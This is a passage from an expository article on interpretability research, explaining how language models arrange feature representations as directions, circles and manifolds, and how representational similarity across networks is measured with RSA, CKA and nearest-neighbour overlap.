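The paper explains the difference by distinguishing presence-coding from value-coding features. A presence-coding feature indicates whether something is present, such as the word "January". Each month then has its own direction, and the circle consists of twelve directions that overlap because the months are correlated. A value-coding feature gives a quantity, such as the sine or cosine of an angle. The network then needs only two directions, which can be perpendicular, and the circle consists of the points where different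 inputs fall in the plane they span. Neighbouring numbers are close because they have similar values, even if no two features overlap.

A second network codes values as a map. It learned to give the compass direction of one city from another among the 1,000 most populous American cities. A linear probe trained on some of the cities' vectors predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the two coordinate directions reduced the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing just those two reduced it to 22%. By design, no two cities occurred together unusually often in the training pairs, so the map must have come from the task. An analyst who finds a circle or a map can likewise check whether its layout matches which features are active together in the training data. If it does, constructive interference is a plausible cause. If there is no such pattern, the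 network is more likely to be coding a value. This check is harder to apply to language models, because their training text contains correlations of nearly every kind.

### Circles and lines from symmetry

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) predict the shapes mathematically, starting from word embedding models such as word2vec. These models learn only from how often words occur near each other. Each pair of words i and j has a score of approximately log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)), where P_ij is the probability that the two words occur together and P_i and P_j are their individual probabilities. The score is positive if the words occur together more often than chance would predict. The embedding keeps the leading eigenvectors of the table of scores. An eigenvector is a list of values, one for each word, that multiplication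 by the table only scales by a constant, called its eigenvalue. Eigenvectors with large eigenvalues contribute most to the embedding.

The theory assumes that the score for two months depends only on the interval between them, a property called translation symmetry. Four seasons are enough to see the consequence. Suppose that the score is 4 for a season with itself, 2 for neighbouring seasons and 1 for opposite ones. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the eigenvectors are:

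- (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 9
- (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), both with eigenvalue 3
- (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 1

The largest pattern is the same for every season, so it doesn't distinguish them. The next two put winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), four points on a circle in calendar order. Any other scores with the same symmetry would give the same patterns, with different eigenvalues. The smallest pattern alternates from season to season. Faster oscillations like this one make the curve ripple out of the plane. With twelve months, the patterns are sine and cosine waves.

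Because historical years don't wrap around, the same reasoning gives an open curve, whose leading component runs steadily from the earliest year to the latest. With the faster waves added, a weighted sum of components can approximate the year itself, which is why linear probes can read dates. The squared error of the best probe falls roughly in proportion to 1/r, where r is the number of components it uses. For places on a map, which need two coordinates, it falls more slowly, as 1/√r. Karkada and colleagues found that word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal activations of large language models closely match these predictions, although the proofs cover only the word embeddings.

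Months that are close in the year, such as December and January, have similar relations to thousands of other words. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" occurs more often with "August". Karkada and colleagues tested whether these relations are enough to arrange the months by deleting every co-occurrence score between two months from a table for 25,000 words. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months on a circle in the right order. (The analysis left out "May", which is also a common verb.) Adding a handful of strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the circle, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not.

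Given that result, "co-occurrence" in this explanation should include appearing with the same other words. Two words can have similar vectors for this reason even if they never appear together. This helps explain why synonyms have similar vectors, although writers often use one instead of the other. It also makes the geometry robust. The large eigenvalues grow with the number of words that a shared variable such as the season affects, so changing the 144 entries for the months has little effect on the leading patterns.

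### Hierarchies from co-occurrence

A tree of categories has a different symmetry. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* starts from the observation that words occur together less often the further apart they are in WordNet, with a roughly exponential decline. Take flower and tree as two kinds of plant, and bird and fish as two kinds of animal. Suppose that the score is 4 for a word with itself, 2 within the same kingdom and 1 across kingdoms. The eigenvectors, in the order flower, tree, bird, fish, are now:

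- (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 8
- (1, 1, −1, −1), with eigenvalue 4
- (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), both with eigenvalue 2

The largest pattern after the uniform one separates plants from animals, and the smaller ones separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. The paper proves that this order, from broad divisions to fine ones, holds for any complete binary tree in which the score is positive and falls with distance. It then tests the prediction on thousands of 15-word trees sampled from WordNet. The leading patterns in word2vec and in the output vectors of the language model Gemma 2B matched the predicted ones much better than when the vectors were randomly reassigned to words.

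This shuffle keeps the tree intact, as a fair baseline for Park and colleagues' hierarchies would. The test also uses the vectors of individual words, so overlapping lists of category members can't create the result. The paper's second test is weaker. Vectors built only from the fitted decline in co-occurrence reproduce the nearly perpendicular parent-to-child steps that Park and colleagues found, while randomly chosen parents do not. But nested word lists alone can produce such steps, as they did for the invented categories.

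### What SAE dictionaries add

The theories about word statistics treat words as the features, but features inside a language model can be more abstract. Li and colleagues examined whether features that fire together also point in similar directions. They took about 16,000 SAE features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b and ran 50,000 documents through the model, counting two features as co-occurring if both fired within the same block of 256 tokens. They then grouped the features twice, once using only these counts and once using only the cosine similarities between decoder vectors.

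The two divisions agreed far more than expected by chance, by 954 standard deviations when compared with shuffled labels. Features for code and mathematics, for example, formed one region. The figure depends on the size of the data set as well as the strength of the relation, and it describes broad groups of features, not exact angles. The match also varies by layer, since neighbouring features were less likely to fire together in layer 0 than in layer 12.

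Li and colleagues also searched for parallelograms like the one formed by "man", "woman", "king" and "queen", and at first found mostly noise. In an early layer, the differences between word activations varied most along a direction that tracked word length. "Switzerland" is much longer than "Austria", "Vienna" and "Bern", and this distorted the parallelogram that should have linked the countries to their capitals. Parallelograms became much clearer after the researchers used a projection to remove such directions. However, the projection was designed to separate known relations, so some improvement was inevitable.

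The SAE's dictionary may itself contribute to the tendency of features that fire together to point in similar directions. A larger SAE often splits one feature into several narrower ones with similar directions. If these fire in the same documents, the effect of splitting a single feature could be mistaken for evidence of how the network arranges many features. Li and colleagues do not explain why the structure forms.

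### Separating co-occurrence, meaning and effect

"December" and "January" appear in similar contexts, have related meanings and make similar words likely to follow. We cannot determine from their cosine alone which of these it reflects. The best-supported explanation for similar directions is that the features appear in similar contexts, which usually means their meanings are related too. But the network of city pairs produced a map without such correlations, so the task can also lead to similar directions. Other experiments further separate these explanations.

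One possible source of similarity is the output, since two contexts that are often followed by the same words require similar predictions and so should get similar activations. But long passages rarely repeat, so almost every long context in the training data has only one next word. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, point out that this ought to be a problem because of neural collapse. When a classifier trains for long enough on balanced classes with one correct label per input, the final activations for different classes tend to end up equally far apart, so those for cars are no closer to those for trucks than to those for dogs.

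To study how activations change before they become equally separated, Zhao and colleagues trained transformers on 800 inputs, each consisting of an identifying number, a shade of red or blue, and a variant of one of four shapes. The correct output was one of eight labels, such as "red circle". The training objective treats "red circle" as equally different from "red square" and "blue star". Yet after 30 passes through the data, inputs that shared a colour or a shape had more similar activations. By 10,000 passes, the largest model had moved most of the way towards separating the labels equally.

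Shared outputs can't explain the early similarity in this experiment, but shared inputs might explain some of it, because the same token for dark red can occur with both a circle and a square. Either way, the meaning of an angle between features can depend on when it is measured during training. Two features might be close because the network learned their common properties first, even though the fully trained network would separate them.

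Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, directly tested how feature directions affect a model's output. They built 32 directions from pairs of opposites, such as beautiful and ugly, by averaging the differences between the words' activations in two Llama models. They then added one direction to the activations for a word like "piano" and asked the model to place the word on a different scale, such as soft to hard. The answer shifted more when the added direction had a higher cosine with that scale's direction. The cosines also predicted how strongly people's ratings on the two scales were correlated in a survey of 1,750 Americans.

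The overlap therefore has consequences, at least when someone intervenes. It is harder to show that the features themselves overlap, because averaging over words can mix several features into one direction. Suppose that beauty and softness have perpendicular directions of length 1, but the words chosen for "beautiful" are also softer on average than their opposites, by half a unit for each unit of beauty. The averaged direction is then beauty plus half of softness, and its cosine with softness is 0.45. Steering along it would increase the softness the model assigns to a piano because the direction includes softness. Word pairs balanced for softness would distinguish this mixing from a real overlap.

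Related meanings can also have a cosine similarity close to zero. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) compared water words with temperatures in Gemma-2-2b. The step from "icy water" to "boiling water" corresponds to the step from 1 °C to 100 °C, but matching steps had an average cosine of only 0.07. They then measured how similar each step was to every other step within its own domain. The two tables of similarities had a rank correlation of 0.62, compared with an average of 0.31 when the labels were shuffled. The model had therefore arranged the two sets of concepts in partly the same way, but along different directions. The connection did not appear in SAE features either, since none of the 20 features most active for "boiling water" was among the top 20 for 100 °C.

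## Curved representations and the meaning of distance

The circle of months and the map of cities are representation manifolds, which are curves or surfaces in activation space along which the value of a feature varies. A single feature direction can indicate how much of something is present, while a manifold can also indicate which month, colour or year it is. Unlike the members of a cluster, which only lie close together, the points of a manifold have an order or layout, and there may be meaningful points between any two of them.

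Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, express this with a small change to the linear representation hypothesis. They write an activation as a sum over the features f that are present in the input x:

h(x) = Σ_f ρ_f(x) v_f(x).

ρ_f(x) is the strength of the feature, and v_f(x) is a vector of length 1. In the usual version of the hypothesis, v_f is the same for every input. Here it can vary, and its values form the manifold. For a text about a red car, ρ_f(x) indicates how strongly colour is present, and v_f(x) indicates that the colour is red.

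### When path length recovers distance

Modell and colleagues treat a feature as a set of values with a distance between each pair. For example, hues form a circle, years form a line, and a feature that can only be present or absent has a single value. Their theory also requires two assumptions.

The weaker assumption is that each value has its own point on the manifold and that the mapping between values and points is continuous in both directions. A cycle of values must then appear as a closed loop, and a range of values as a curve with two ends. However, the loop could still be stretched in one place and squashed in another, so this assumption doesn't give distances a meaning.

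The stronger assumption is that, for values close enough together, the cosine similarity between their vectors depends only on the distance d between the values, and falls as d grows. Distances along the manifold then follow in a few steps:

1. For two vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance equals 2 minus twice their cosine.
2. For small d, the cosine is approximately 1 − cd², where c is a positive constant.
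3. The squared straight-line distance is therefore about 2cd², and the distance itself is about √(2c) × d.
4. To measure a long path, we can cut it into tiny steps and add them up. Each step is √(2c) times as long as the matching step between values, so the whole path is too.

The length of the shortest path along the manifold is therefore proportional to the length of the shortest path between the values. The straight-line distance between two distant points may not be, because the approximation in step 2 holds only for nearby points.

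Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, so that neighbours are 51.4° apart.

| Days apart | Cosine similarity | Straight-line distance | Distance along the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 2 | −0.22 | 1.56 | 1.80 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 1.95 | 2.69 |

Along the circle, Monday is three times as far from Thursday as from Tuesday, just as it is in the calendar. In a straight line, it is only about 2.2 times as far, because the line cuts across the circle and the third day adds much less distance than the first. Ranking pairs of days by cosine would therefore put them in the right order but distort their relative distances.

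Modell and colleagues suggest that a network may store a simple quantity like a year on a curve, even though a straight line could hold it, because the curve lets later layers compute more with a linear readout. If a network stores a number z between 0 and 1 on a straight line, a linear readout can only rise or fall steadily with z. If it stores z as the point (z, z²), the readout weights (4, −4) give 4z − 4z², which is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle, so one linear readout can detect middling values. This benefit is plausible, but Karkada and colleagues showed that word statistics alone can also produce rippling curves.

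### Dates, years and a robot's wrist

To test the theory, Modell and colleagues took text embeddings of colour names and dates of the year from an OpenAI model, and activations for the years 1900 to 1999 from GPT-2 small. They estimated path length by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and finding the shortest route through the links. For dates, path length correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between them, counted around the year. Colours formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel, but the distances fitted less well.

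The years were in nearly perfect order along their curve, but path length was not proportional to the number of years between them, because recent years were further apart. Path length matched the distance between years almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.99, when Modell and colleagues placed the years on a logarithmic scale counting back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release. On that scale, the step from 1989 to 1999 is log(30/20), or 0.41, and the step from 1900 to 1910 is log(119/109), or 0.09.

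This result is weaker evidence than the correlation suggests. Modell and colleagues chose the new scale after calendar time had failed to fit, and some scale always fits an unbranched curve, since one could define the distance between two years as the path length between their points. It is still interesting that such a simple scale works. For the text embeddings, the fit also required keeping only a few principal components (the directions of greatest variation). They note that the discarded components often had clear structure too, so similarity in the full space probably reflects more than hue or date.

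Robots offer a cleaner test because a simulator can change one physical quantity and hold the rest fixed. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) did this with MolmoBot, a model that turns camera images and instructions into arm movements. The gripper's position occupied three dimensions with little distortion, and straight movements in the room produced nearly straight paths in activation space, so straight-line distance between activations is a good guide to distance in the room. The wrist's angle traced an open arc instead of a circle because the joint cannot turn all the way round.

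The network represented distance to the target object, a single number, along two nearly perpendicular directions, one for distances under 15 cm and one for 15 to 70 cm. Erasing 32 directions that carried long-range distance made it unreadable from the activations but left short-range distance readable. Plotted along the two directions, the activations trace an L. A point 3 units from the corner on one arm and a point 4 units from the corner on the other are 7 units apart along the L but only 5 in a straight line. Straight-line distance therefore understates distance along the path, as it does on the circle, even though each arm of the L is straight.

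### Arithmetic with weekdays and months

The circle of weekdays became the standard example of a manifold because Engels and colleagues showed that changing it changes a model's answers. They distinguished a circular feature like this one from two simpler features that happen to share a plane. Latitude and longitude could be two separate features if they vary independently, and dog breeds could be many features that never occur together. The two coordinates of a circle fit neither case, because knowing one narrows down the other and both are usually active.

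The prompts asked questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the 49 weekday questions and 143 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also had circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so having a circle doesn't mean a model can calculate with it.

Engels and colleagues reduced the activations on the starting day's token to five principal components and trained a linear probe to place each day on a circle. They then moved the activation to the position of a different day and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average value. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day, so the plane was enough to represent the starting day. In another test, on Mistral, they tried points throughout the plane and found that the angle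 largely determined which answer scored highest.

This doesn't show how the model does the sum. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Feucht et al., 2026) found that a model can represent cyclic concepts on a circle without using the circle for the computation, according to a summary by Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026). The two findings are compatible if the circle supplies the starting day and some other mechanism does the addition.

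Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a curve to represent a quantity with many more values, the number of characters so far in a line of text. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a case in which a model does manipulate a curved manifold, to determine when to break the line.

### Steering along the curve

If a manifold reflects how a model organises a concept, moving an activation along the manifold should produce more natural outputs than moving it in a straight line. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages (*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, 2026). They averaged the layer-28 activations for all questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They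 fitted a second curve through the model's average output probabilities.

Distances along the two curves matched closely. Straight-line distances between activations were a worse guide to distances along the output curve, especially for ages:

| Concept | Correlation using path length | Correlation using straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
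| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Wurgaft and colleagues then replaced the model's activation with points along each route. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along straight lines, probability jumped between values that were not neighbours, and near the midpoint an unrelated word was sometimes more likely than any valid answer. By the paper's measure, outputs along the curve were on average 2.8 times closer than outputs along straight lines to those the model produces without intervention.

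When the days of the week are evenly spaced around a unit circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is not much closer to some days than to others. It is only 0.22 from the centre, 0.81 from Tuesday and Wednesday, and 1.22 from Saturday, the most distant day. The midpoint of the arc from Monday to Thursday is 0.45 from Tuesday and Wednesday and much farther from every other day.

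They also worked backwards from points on the output curve, searching for activations that would produce those outputs. The resulting paths followed the activation curve better than a straight line did. For weekdays, the R² was 0.77 for the paths and 0.42 for the straight line. For ages, the figures were 0.47 and 0.24, so the agreement was far from complete.

*The World Inside Neural Networks*, a post from Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of this work took place, illustrates the idea with a network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. The network's activations for the car's different positions form a curve. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up and down the hill. Steering in a straight line between two positions produced garbled images, except where the line crossed another part of the curve and the car jumped to the position represented there.

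There are two reasons to be cautious about the language-model results. First, layer 28 of 32 is close to the output, so few computations remain between the activation and the word probabilities, and some agreement between the two curves is expected. Second, the researchers had data only at the averages, and everything between them came from the fitted curve.

### What lies between Monday and Tuesday

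Gupta and colleagues tested whether the points between the weekdays represent anything in the model. In sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", they moved the activation on the day's token around the fitted ring in equal steps, this time at layer 2. Activations in later layers barely changed near each weekday but changed rapidly between one day and the next. The regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from each day, like the spokes of a wheel. Steering at layer 28 gave the smoother change that Wurgaft and colleagues had seen.

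Low sensitivity is only indirect evidence of separate states. Earlier work found it around naturally occurring activations, but Gupta and colleagues admit that nobody knows how reliable this sign is. The output words for the days also contribute to the pattern, though a weaker staircase remained after the researchers excluded those words.

The more convincing tests looked for inputs that would fall between the days. Time of day is an obvious candidate, because Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" shifts the activation towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but for clock times it was at most 6.3°, compared with 44 to 60° between neighbouring days. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted the activation about as much as clock times did. When the model had to predict an hour, moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the prediction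 by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far in a direction outside the ring's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

Uncertainty is another candidate, since some networks arrange probability distributions geometrically, but the results count against it. Given sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved inwards along one day's spoke, then outwards along the other's once the sentence favoured that day, rather than around the ring.

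The weekday ring therefore seems to consist of seven separate states in calendar order. If so, there is no path to measure under the theory of Modell and colleagues, because seven values give only seven points, and the length of the arc between two of them depends on the curve an analyst draws. The ratio of 3 still holds in a weaker sense, because the route from Monday to Thursday through Tuesday and Wednesday has three equal straight steps, whatever lies between the days. Gupta and colleagues leave open whether concepts that do vary continuously, such as colour, behave differently.

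### Straight directions inside curved shapes

A model can also represent a quantity on a curve but use only a linear component of the representation. Suppose a network stores the number n as the point (n, cos n, sin n), which traces a helix as n increases. The first coordinate is linear in n, and the other two are unnecessary for tasks that depend only on the number's size.

Hindupur and colleagues found something like this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when they asked it for the larger of two two-digit numbers. The activations for the numbers formed a curved shape. Yet replacing only the part of the activation along one direction, with the value from another prompt, was enough to change the model's choice. From such replacements, the researchers reconstructed the procedure:

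1. The model encodes the size of each number along a direction at that number's position in the text.
2. An attention head in layer 14 copies the size of the first number to the position of the second and writes it along a different direction. The result there is v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂), where y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular directions, and f₁ and f₂ can stretch the number scale unevenly.
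3. Some MLP neurons in layer 14 compare the two numbers within limited ranges, such as when both are small. Neurons in layer 15 combine these partial comparisons into an overall answer.

The model computes the position of the larger number, not its value. When the researchers transferred the relevant activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 to one with 3 and 10, the model answered 3, the first number, because the larger number had come first in the original prompt. The same approach also explained comparisons of three numbers.

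This doesn't contradict the findings on character counts or weekdays. A single direction can represent the order of numbers, which is enough to decide which of two is larger, but it can't represent the wrap from Sunday to Monday that adding days requires. No single distance between two numbers is therefore right for every purpose. For example, 19 and 29 could share a point on a circle that tracks the last digit and still be well apart along the direction that tracks size.

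A shape can also belong to a different concept from the one an analyst set out to find. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the final digit, 1, follows from multiplying 3 by 7 to get 21. A probe for the final digit might therefore pick up the representation of 21. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested for this in three language models doing addition and multiplication with numbers up to 99. They analysed the activations at the equals sign that ends each problem, and asked four questions about each concept:

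- Can a linear method distinguish its values better than chance?
- Do the activations fit a named shape, such as a circle or helix, clearly better than a generic smooth curve?
- Does the evidence for the shape grow stronger after removing a list of related concepts?
- Does intervening on the directions that contain the shape change the model's answer?

Each combination of model, task, layer, concept and preprocessing counted as one case. With unprocessed activations, 89% of cases passed the first test. The strongest comparisons all favoured a torus (a doughnut shape) or a ribbon (a helix whose radius changes with the value). Of the 1,330 cases where the third question could be answered, only 19% had a shape that belonged to the concept itself by this standard, and 46 passed all four tests.

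The figure of 46 probably overstates the problem. Kumar and colleagues count a shape as inherited if removing the related concepts makes no difference, and a concept that other quantities fully determine, like the final digit, is expected to fail this test. Inherited shapes also affected the answer about as often as the others. The test therefore mostly concerns what to call a shape. That still matters for similarity, because an analyst who measures distances between "final digits" may be measuring distances between products.

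### How sparse autoencoders divide a manifold

An SAE rebuilds each activation from a few straight directions, which fits a curve poorly. Two perpendicular directions can describe any point on a circle, but most points need both at once, and training penalises the use of many directions. Engels and colleagues therefore expect the SAE to tend to learn a larger set of vectors spread around the circle. For a point at 45° on a unit circle, two perpendicular directions need coefficients of 0.71 each, or 1.41 in total, while a vector pointing straight at the point needs only 1. Modell and colleagues conjecture that this tendency also explains much of the splitting of one feature into several narrower ones in larger SAEs.

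Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes three outcomes from training SAEs on artificial shapes. In "shattering", each point on the shape gets its own feature. In "compact capture", a few shared features act as coordinates for the whole shape. In "dilution", a moderate number of features cover overlapping regions. SAEs trained on real networks showed dilution. On a manifold for temperature, for example, one feature was active for cold weather and its effects, and another for extreme heat.

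The SAE features that together represent a manifold can be hard to recognise as parts of it. The other Goodfire post describes a manifold of words arranged by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" at one end to "wire" at the other, with "car" in between. An SAE rebuilt it from 23 features. Their automatic labels included words beginning with "Hor", the prefix "morph" and descriptions of triangles, but none mentioned rhyme.

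If two SAE features are pieces of one manifold, their cosine measures how far apart they are along it, and it can be strongly negative. With one feature for each weekday on the unit circle, Monday and Thursday would have a cosine of −0.90, as one might expect of opposites. One of the methods Engels and colleagues used could still find such groups by cosine. It linked only pairs whose cosine was above a threshold, then grouped all features connected by a chain of links, so Monday and Thursday would be grouped through Tuesday and Wednesday.

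Goodfire instead groups features by statistical dependence between their firing patterns, and reports finding many recognisable manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B. Engels and colleagues had found nothing interesting when they grouped features by how often they fired together. The results may differ because features on the same manifold often fire in place of one another, which makes their firing patterns dependent even though they don't fire together. The post gives successful examples but not the number of groups that had no clear meaning, so it is hard to judge how well the newer method works in general.

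### Context moves the points

In a transformer, the activation for a word depends on the preceding text, although so far each word or value has been given one position, usually an average over many prompts. Gupta and colleagues measured this dependence using nearly 50,000 excerpts from web pages, each ending in a weekday. The activations for any one day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius, compared with a distance of 0.90 times the radius between neighbouring days. They then replaced the final word of each excerpt with each of the other days and subtracted the average of the seven activations, which reduced the spread to 0.23. Most of the scatter had come from context shifting all seven days together, which left the distances between them largely unchanged.

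The effect is less uniform across a varied vocabulary. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in prompts that emphasised aspects such as sensory properties or feelings, then measured how far and in which direction each word's activation moved. No shift common to all words could explain these movements, and the most important direction accounted for only 7 to 15% of the variation. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less, and concrete words moved in more consistent directions than abstract ones, although these correlations were modest (roughly −0.2 to −0.4). Weekdays may move together because they are close in meaning and fit into the same sentences.

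A prompt can even change how a model arranges its representations of words. In *In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), as Wurgaft and colleagues describe it, researchers assigned arbitrary words to the points of a grid or another network. The prompt listed the words encountered on a random walk, which moved repeatedly from a point to one of its neighbours. When the list was long enough, the model's activations for the words took on the layout of the grid, and the model predicted words adjacent to the current one. Two words with unrelated meanings could end up with nearby activations because the walk often went from one to the other.

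Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the experiment with a grid of 25 words and a larger cylinder, and fitted surfaces to the activations. The grid's surface was domed because a random walk visits the middle more often than the edges. Even so, distances along the activation surface had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along a matching surface for the outputs, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances on the grid and 0.81 on the cylinder. Steering along one dimension of the grid's surface moved the predictions up or down the grid with almost no change in horizontal position. Subtracting an average, as Gupta and colleagues did, can correct for a context that shifts every word equally, but not for one that rearranges the words like this, so the distance between the same two words has to be measured separately for each context.

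## Comparing the similarity structure of different networks

The distance between two words can depend on the prompt even within one network. Comparing two networks adds a more basic difficulty, because their activations are not points in the same space. One network's activations may have 768 numbers and the other's 4,096. Even if both have the same number, their coordinates don't correspond, because training starts from random weights. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) calls the lack of a natural correspondence between the neurons of different networks a key challenge for analysing them.

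The distance between the activations for "cat" and "dog" is a single number in any network. Researchers can therefore run the same inputs through two networks, make a table for each network showing the distance or similarity between every pair of activations, and compare the two tables.

### Three comparisons of the same four inputs

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe how it can compare a model with a brain region, or one species with another, since all it needs is a table of distances from each. It takes four steps:

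1. Run the same inputs through both networks. Suppose network A gives cat (0, 0), dog (0, 1), car (4, 0) and bus (4, 3), while network B gives cat (0, 0, 0), dog (0, 0, 2), car (3, 0, 0) and bus (3, 1, 0).
2. Calculate the distance between every pair of inputs within each network.
3. Rank the distances within each network.
4. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of ranks.

| Pair | Distance in A | Rank in A | Distance in B | Rank in B |
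|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 1.00 | 1 | 2.00 | 2 |
| car, bus | 3.00 | 2 | 1.00 | 1 |
| cat, car | 4.00 | 3 | 3.00 | 3 |
| dog, car | 4.12 | 4 | 3.61 | 5 |
| dog, bus | 4.47 | 5 | 3.74 | 6 |
| cat, bus | 5.00 | 6 | 3.16 | 4 |

The correlation is 0.77. Both networks separate animals from vehicles, but the animal farthest from the bus differs between them. When step 2 uses cosine distance, as it does in many studies, activations that lie in a narrow cone or have a few dominant coordinates can also distort the comparison.

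Kornblith and colleagues introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Let X and Y hold the two networks' activations, with one row per input, after subtracting each network's mean activation. Linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The formula is easier to understand in another form. If we make a table of the dot products between all pairs of inputs in each network, including each input with itself, and write each table out as one long vector, CKA is the cosine similarity between the two vectors. For the four inputs it is 177/(18 × 10.66), or 0.92.

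Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap compares only each input's nearest neighbours, so it doesn't use most of the table. For each input, we find its k nearest neighbours in each network and calculate the fraction that the two sets share, then average over all inputs. With k = 1, every input in the table has the same nearest neighbour in both networks (the cat's is the dog, the car's is the bus), so the overlap is 1.

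| Measure | Score here | Changes to one network that never affect the score | What the score depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (ranked straight-line distances) | 0.77 | Rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly scaling the activations, or any change that keeps the distances in order | The order of all distances, short and long |
| Linear CKA | 0.92 | Rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly scaling the activations | The sizes of all dot products, above all the large ones |
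| Nearest-neighbour overlap | 1 | Any change that keeps every input's k nearest neighbours | Which inputs are closest to each other |

Network B's vehicle representations could be a hundred times farther from its animal representations without changing the overlap. But stretching the space along one axis can change all three scores, even if later weights compensate for the stretch so that the network behaves as before.

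### The Platonic representation hypothesis

By 2024, there were many reports of separately trained networks learning similar representations. In model stitching, for instance, researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer, and the combination often works well. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that such cases are part of a general trend, in which networks that differ in training objective, data and modality (the type of input, such as text or images) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things, which correspond to the training data in the hypothesis.

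Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more of a standard set of visual tasks had more similar representations. They then gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models, and measured the average fraction of ten nearest neighbours that an image and its caption shared. Language models that were better at predicting text had more overlap with the vision models. The highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two of the ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong alignment plus noise, or poor alignment with large differences still to explain.

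"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why the representations of different networks converge. A model that must do many tasks has fewer representations to choose from, since each one has to work for all the tasks. Larger models are better at finding the best representation, if there is one. Training also favours simple solutions, which limits the choice further.

They also gave a mathematical argument based on the co-occurrence score that Karkada and colleagues used for word embeddings. Some learning methods make the dot product between two activations equal to this score, up to a constant. If every event in the world had exactly one image and one caption, and no two events shared either, two captions would occur together exactly as often as the matching images. The scores would then be the same for both, so a text model and an image model trained with these methods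 would end up with the same table of dot products.

Real images and captions don't match one to one. A caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, and, to use Huh and colleagues' example, no picture conveys the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expected this missing information to limit alignment, and more detailed captions did raise the alignment scores.

### What unrelated networks would score

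These scores mean little unless we know what two unrelated networks would score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, estimate this by randomly reassigning the captions to the images and recalculating the score, which leaves each network's own geometry intact but breaks the link between the two. Repeating this a few hundred times gives a null distribution, the range of scores to expect if there is no relation.

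In the four-input example, a perfect nearest-neighbour overlap is weak evidence of similarity. There are only three ways to divide four inputs into two pairs, so a random shuffle would produce the same overlap a third of the time.

Gröger and colleagues set a threshold τ at the 95th percentile of the scores and convert each score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if s is below τ. With a threshold of 0.20, for example, a score of 0.30 becomes 0.125, while a perfect score remains 1. The conversion corrects for two effects that make larger models look more alike.

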